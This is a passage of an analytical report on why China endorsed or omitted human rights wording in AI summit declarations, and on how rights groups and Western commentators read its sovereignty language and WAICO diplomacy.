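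The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. A British spokesperson said it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to reports that CSIS summarises. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Neither government is on record as objecting to the human rights wording.

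Signatures on the Paris statement are therefore a poor measure of support for human rights, since China signed a text containing the phrase "human rights based" while Britain and the United States did not. In the same speech, Vance ruled out working with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda", an evident reference to China. Some opponents of the statement thought it too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the draft vague and unambitious.

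China could only accept or reject the Paris text as a whole, and its attractions included help for developing countries, UN-led discussions and a chance to appear cooperative when the United States did not. Accepting three references to human rights that imposed no duties was a small concession. That may be the whole explanation, but the signature is also consistent with Chinese officials finding the wording unobjectionable because they understand human rights mainly as development.

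Chinese coverage included the phrase "human rights-based". China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, names China in its first sentence and then repeats that the summit's approach will enable AI to be "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), did the same. Xinhua left out the later reference to human rights law and gave more space to access, jobs and sustainable development. It reported that the United States had refused to sign, but did not mention Britain's refusal. It also contrasted Vance's attack on regulation with President Emmanuel Macron's support for global rules.

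This was English-language coverage for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of how the government presented the statement at home, but it shows that a state agency was willing to associate China with the phrase abroad. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who represented China in Paris, used different language and did not mention human rights in the remarks that RTHK reported. He offered to work with other countries to safeguard security, share the achievements of AI and build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy.

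### The sovereignty phrase in the New Delhi declaration

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the previous year's declaration, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and the European Union. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed the text by a day to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. He already had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration was released late on the Saturday. A host who wants as many signatories as possible has good reason to leave out whatever any large group of countries might reject.

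Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its stated objections to the Paris statement. Britain objected that the Paris text was unclear on global governance and thin on national security, but the New Delhi declaration is weaker on both. It has nothing on how to govern AI globally, and its security passage mostly supports voluntary measures by industry. The British government may have changed its priorities, or may not have wanted to decline a second time. Either way, a government's public reasons do not fully explain why it signs.

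China kept a low profile in New Delhi. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described it as "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. He also called China India's "strategic adversary". But China did send an official delegation. Nanda and Joshi (2026), in *China Monitor*, record that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led it. Chen ranked lower than China's representative in Paris, but a vice minister from the same ministry had also represented China at Bletchley. Chen spoke at the plenary session and presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026).

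That account, from a Beijing research institute on AI governance, also contains the best available evidence that China took part in the drafting. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, was the Chinese expert in the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He joined several rounds of preparatory consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. So China had a way to propose changes, and thin attendance in February does not rule out earlier influence. But the institute does not mention sovereignty. Liang's group dealt largely with energy use and efficient AI systems, and the sovereignty phrase is in the preamble.

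Chen's speech on 19 February cannot be the source of the phrase either, because the phrase was already in the Council of the European Union's draft of 10 February. It was still in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) on 13 February. The European Commission had announced in mid-January that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).

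Other governments had their own reasons to want sovereignty language. Brookings observed that "AI sovereignty" was a major theme of the summit and that India's approach was a frequent example. At the summit, the term mostly meant control over a country's own chips, data and models. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a summary on an Indian government-backed information portal, lists respect for national sovereignty as one of the declaration's main points. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, also used the term, telling the summit that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, by which he meant American technology.

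India wrote the declaration and had made sovereign AI part of its own programme, so the simplest explanation is that it also wrote the phrase, though no published account of the drafting confirms this. The evidence about who kept human rights out is no better. The 10 February draft is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, which may or may not have mentioned human rights. If it did, the American delegation had as plausible a motive for removing the mention as the Chinese delegation, given what Washington had found excessive in Paris.

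## How rights groups and Western commentators read China's position

Critics of China's AI diplomacy argue mostly about its motives, on which they disagree, and have written little about who drafted which clause at the summits. Some think China endorses human rights wording because it gives up nothing by doing so. Others worry more about its sovereignty language, which they see as a way for governments to escape outside scrutiny. Still others think that Beijing mainly wants partners and customers, and that Chinese technology will spread Chinese norms more effectively than any text.

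### Endorsement without cost

Critics who give China's endorsement little weight note that the declarations are not legally binding, so a government can accept human rights wording without changing any law. China accepted such wording at Bletchley and Paris, and its conduct at home did not improve. These critics conclude that its endorsement is not evidence that it intends to respect human rights.

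Rights groups had already made similar criticisms of China's conduct at the UN. In *Latest UN review displays China's disregard for human rights, UN findings*, the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights accuses China of refusing to follow up its "high rhetoric on human rights" with concrete action. The group was responding to a 4 July 2024 session on China's latest Universal Periodic Review, the procedure in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. Three days earlier, the General Assembly had adopted China's AI resolution, which includes a paragraph on respecting human rights.

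*UK* (2025), published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 in the week of the Paris summit, is about British policy towards China, not AI. It cites the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a binding, registered treaty in which China promised to preserve Hong Kong's freedoms. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the treaty in 2017 as a historical document, and ARTICLE 19 wanted Britain to bear this in mind in any future agreement. A summit declaration is unlikely to restrain Beijing if a binding treaty did not.

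In November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, fifteen governments, including those of Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, issued the *Joint Statement on the Human Rights Situation in China* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2025). They cite credible reports of arbitrary detention, forced labour and "unlawful or arbitrary uses of mass surveillance". They also accuse the Chinese state of using censorship and surveillance, online and offline, to control information and punish people who challenge official accounts.

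This is evidence that serious abuses continued after China had endorsed two declarations with human rights wording. It is weaker evidence about the declarations, because the fifteen governments mention neither AI nor the summits and do not compare China's conduct before and after. Only four of the fifteen belong to the European Union, and France and Germany did not join. But governments have many reasons for joining or avoiding such a statement, so the small number that joined is little evidence of whether the allegations are true.

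The best reply is that the argument applies to every endorser. India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and co-chaired the Paris summit, yet Amnesty International's *Global/India* reports that mass surveillance is expanding in India and that an automated system in Telangana state has excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Nobody could have predicted either development from the texts India endorsed.

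That reply is a strong objection to treating China's signature as uniquely insincere, but it doesn't make the signature more informative. The legal obligations behind the wording also differ from country to country. India, unlike China, has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a declaration's reference to human rights law covers duties that India already has.

Cao (2025) reports in *China pursues AI to benefit all* that the day after the Paris summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China's signature demonstrated its commitment to promoting AI development and governance. In the remarks Cao reports, Guo did not present the signature as a commitment to human rights.

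The idea that the phrase commits China to nothing also fails to explain why China leaves it out of its own AI programmes. If that were the case, China could add it and deprive its critics of an easy criticism.

### Sovereignty language and outside scrutiny

Michael Caster, who heads ARTICLE 19's work on China, offers an explanation for the omission in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments published in August 2026 by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He argues that China's version of multilateralism rests on cyber sovereignty, under which a government has supreme authority over the networks and data on its territory and need not answer to outsiders for how it uses them. In his view, this produces a model of governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law".

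Caster argues that the model could spread through WAICO, the organisation that China and 28 other countries had founded the month before. In his account, WAICO does not have to replace any existing body. It can bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards until China's approach looks like ordinary good practice and members promote it in more influential forums. He adds that China is also selective about the UN, favouring the state-led parts of the Global Digital Compact over the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. He regards Serbia's place among WAICO's founders as a warning to Europe, but considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

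Chinese diplomacy on human rights gives the argument some support. In June 2026 Li Xiaomei, the deputy head of China's delegation at the Human Rights Council, told Western critics to stop politicising human rights. CGTN's *China defends human rights position, rebuts Western critics at UN Council* (2026) paraphrases her as also calling for more respect for countries' "independently chosen paths of rights development". A month later China's position paper on cyber governance used nearly the same language to assert every country's right to choose its own path of AI development. If governments may choose their own path on rights, it is unclear by what standard anyone else could criticise the result.

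A government that invokes sovereignty is not necessarily claiming freedom from human rights law. States exercise their sovereignty when they ratify human rights treaties, and the UN Charter protects both sovereign equality and human rights. The meaning depends on how a particular government uses the word. Caster examines how China uses it in its own proposals, but he does not discuss the summit declarations, and the sovereignty phrase in the New Delhi text is much narrower than anything he describes.

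A Chinese text also seems to count against Caster. In July 2025 China's ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, spoke at the Human Rights Council for more than 70 countries. Their first proposal was that AI development should fully respect, promote and protect human rights, according to Xinhua's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025). China had organised earlier statements on AI and the rights of disabled people, children and women. Chinese diplomats therefore do not always avoid the phrase in texts they draft. But the 2025 statement was about accessibility, and its other proposals concerned shared benefits and more money and technical support for developing countries. Caster could fairly answer that China accepts rights language most readily where nobody will use it to examine a state's police or censors.

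China answers the charge by arguing that sovereignty protects weaker states from stronger ones. In its July 2026 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objects to "technological monopoly or exclusionary arrangements" and asks for a non-discriminatory environment for development. In a speech about countries that lack AI, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without coercion. He also wanted governance to focus on building those countries' capacity, according to the ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

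Other countries do depend on the United States for computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A government without such machines has good reason to fear that Washington could cut it off. But China has another 15%, and some campaigners from developing countries see China as part of the problem too. *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (CADE, 2026) quotes two of their networks, which complain that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI.

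China's reply is mostly about foreign pressure on a government, while Caster's charge is mostly about what that government does to people at home. Both descriptions of sovereignty would be accurate if, for example, a small state invoked digital sovereignty to resist American pressure over a purchase of Chinese cameras and then used the cameras to identify protesters.

### Partners, markets and technology

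Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that an assessment of WAICO should start with norms. She notes in the same collection that governance and standards are only one part of its work, and that Chinese officials talk mainly about development and closing the gap in access to AI. Xi Jinping's promises were practical: training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. Much of this was already happening bilaterally, and Blablová sees WAICO for now as a framework for that existing work.

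She infers from this that China gains less by shaping principles directly than by finding more partners, building a group of states that will support its positions at the UN, and opening channels for Chinese AI. Norms may still spread, but through infrastructure and models that other countries build into their own systems. Cheap Chinese models with permissive licences are already popular abroad. According to CEIAS, she also warns that some leading Chinese models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety rules, so weak safeguards could spread the same way. She adds that WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing.

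In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment article from May, Basu (2026) argues that China used to rely on exporting infrastructure but has now also turned to rewriting the norms and institutions of AI governance. He calls the two efforts "two sides of the same coin", with exports increasing China's material power and diplomacy making its state-centred approach look legitimate. In his view, the texts matter because they create favourable conditions for the technology.

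As an example of how a product can spread a norm, Basu describes a Chinese language model that censors material on the right to protest wherever someone deploys it. He presents this as a possibility and does not report a test. Companies that download an open model can retrain it, though many will probably keep its default behaviour.

Two of his other points need correction. He says the General Assembly resolution that China sponsored in 2024 connects AI with national sovereignty, but it does not mention sovereignty and refers to human rights repeatedly. He also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed, but less than two months later, 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement. His more general prediction has held up better. He expected developing countries to take Chinese technology and training without adopting China's whole outlook, since many of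 them also see value in human rights safeguards.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) connects the texts to trade more directly. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of China's regulatory standards to lower barriers for Chinese companies that export AI models and to raise costs for American ones. Their concern is American competitiveness, not human rights, though commentators often conflate the two.

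The size of the market for Chinese AI is hard to judge. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND that found American language models received about 93% of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. That count excludes models that people download and run themselves, as many users of Chinese AI do. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that open models attract users but leave their makers with little power to charge for them. If China's aim is commercial, open models bring it influence much sooner than profit.

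Andy Mok, a senior research fellow at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, accepts that Chinese technology is spreading and defends it. Cao reports that he sees the chatbot company DeepSeek as an example of China's wish to provide global public goods, and its success as evidence against the idea that only the American model can produce progress. An AI model that anyone can download does come close to a public good, but Mok's point is about access, and a free model can still block discussion of a banned party. *China's vision for global AI governance*, a defence of Chinese policy from Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing university's security centre, argues that governance succeeds because countries build institutions, not because they issue declarations, and Blablová would presumably agree.

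The search for partners also explains why China used human rights wording in the General Assembly and at the Human Rights Council but left it out in Shanghai, where it could set the terms itself. The other two arguments have trouble explaining this. A government that chose its wording to suit each audience would behave this way. But this motive is inferred from China's behaviour, and a government that disliked the wording but sometimes had to concede it might behave in much the same way.

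### Other governments that left human rights out

These readings assume that omitting human rights reveals something particular to China. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a useful comparison because many governments spoke there on the same subject.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compares some of the statements made by governments and groups of countries. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of friends of AI capacity-building that China and Zambia co-chair didn't mention them either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law.

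The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for full respect for national sovereignty and national circumstances. It also called for transparency, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination. This balance is close to that in China's own texts, but China was one of many countries in the coalition, and Uruguay's diplomats delivered the statement. Speaking for his or her own country at the Dialogue's session on human rights, Uruguay's representative described AI's impact on the protection of those rights as critical, according to a United Nations transcript. Brazil, another member of the coalition, cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights at the same session. A coalition can therefore issue a joint text without human rights wording even when some of its members use that wording freely.

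Japan's example is an even stronger reason not to read too much into an omission. Japan had joined the statement on abuses in China less than eight months before its delegate spoke in Geneva, so it would be hard to call Tokyo indifferent to human rights. *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI’s attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises a speech about trustworthy AI, security risks and AI ecosystems suited to "the unique circumstances of each country and region". The Dialogue had a separate session on human rights, so a delegate with a few minutes to speak could leave the subject to others.

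Sovereignty language does not divide governments neatly either. In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union describes its approach as "grounded in international human rights law" and also hopes for "a sovereign AI ecosystem", meaning its own computing capacity. Basu notes that the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition at the start of 2026. Its remaining members used the UN Dialogue to ask for AI governance based on human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026).

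Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A text that puts development ahead of other concerns will therefore appeal to many officials who have no interest in China's view of human rights.

China stands out for how regularly it omits the phrase "human rights" from its main AI policy texts. Its initiative, action plan and position paper all lack it. By contrast, Japan's flagship text, the guiding principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, includes a request that developers respect human rights. The G7 issued those principles under Japan's presidency, twelve days after China's 2023 initiative. Given that text, the phrase's absence from a short Japanese speech in Geneva means little.

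### Criticism of New Delhi and criticism of China

The New Delhi summit disappointed rights groups, but few of their complaints were about China. In a response that did not mention China, Amnesty International's Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the summit's rhetoric with India's use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems. She thought the summit's push for sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" would encourage a race for power and growth, whatever the consequences. She also thought the summit series had largely failed to produce binding protections.

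The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups, published the article by Hickok and colleagues on its website. Hickok and colleagues write that the declaration "falls short of addressing human rights". China appears in the article only as a signatory, next to the United States. They are more critical of American use of the word "sovereignty". They say the White House and American AI companies increasingly use it to present their products as more respectful of rights than Chinese ones. They also fault the host for keeping civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech.

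The Institute for Human Rights and Business looked at the summit's programme rather than the declaration. Its *India AI Summit* (2026) finds that more than 500 sessions gave little or no attention to job losses, biased welfare systems, badly paid data workers or the effects of data centres on their neighbours. It calls for companies to have concrete duties to assess harm and provide remedies, and it does not mention China either.

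These groups and the critics of China both distrust sovereignty language, but neither Caster nor Basu blames Beijing for what the New Delhi declaration left out, and no public record of the drafting supports doing so. About 90 governments accepted the omission. The European Union was among the endorsers, five months before it told the Global Dialogue that its approach to AI was grounded in human rights law.
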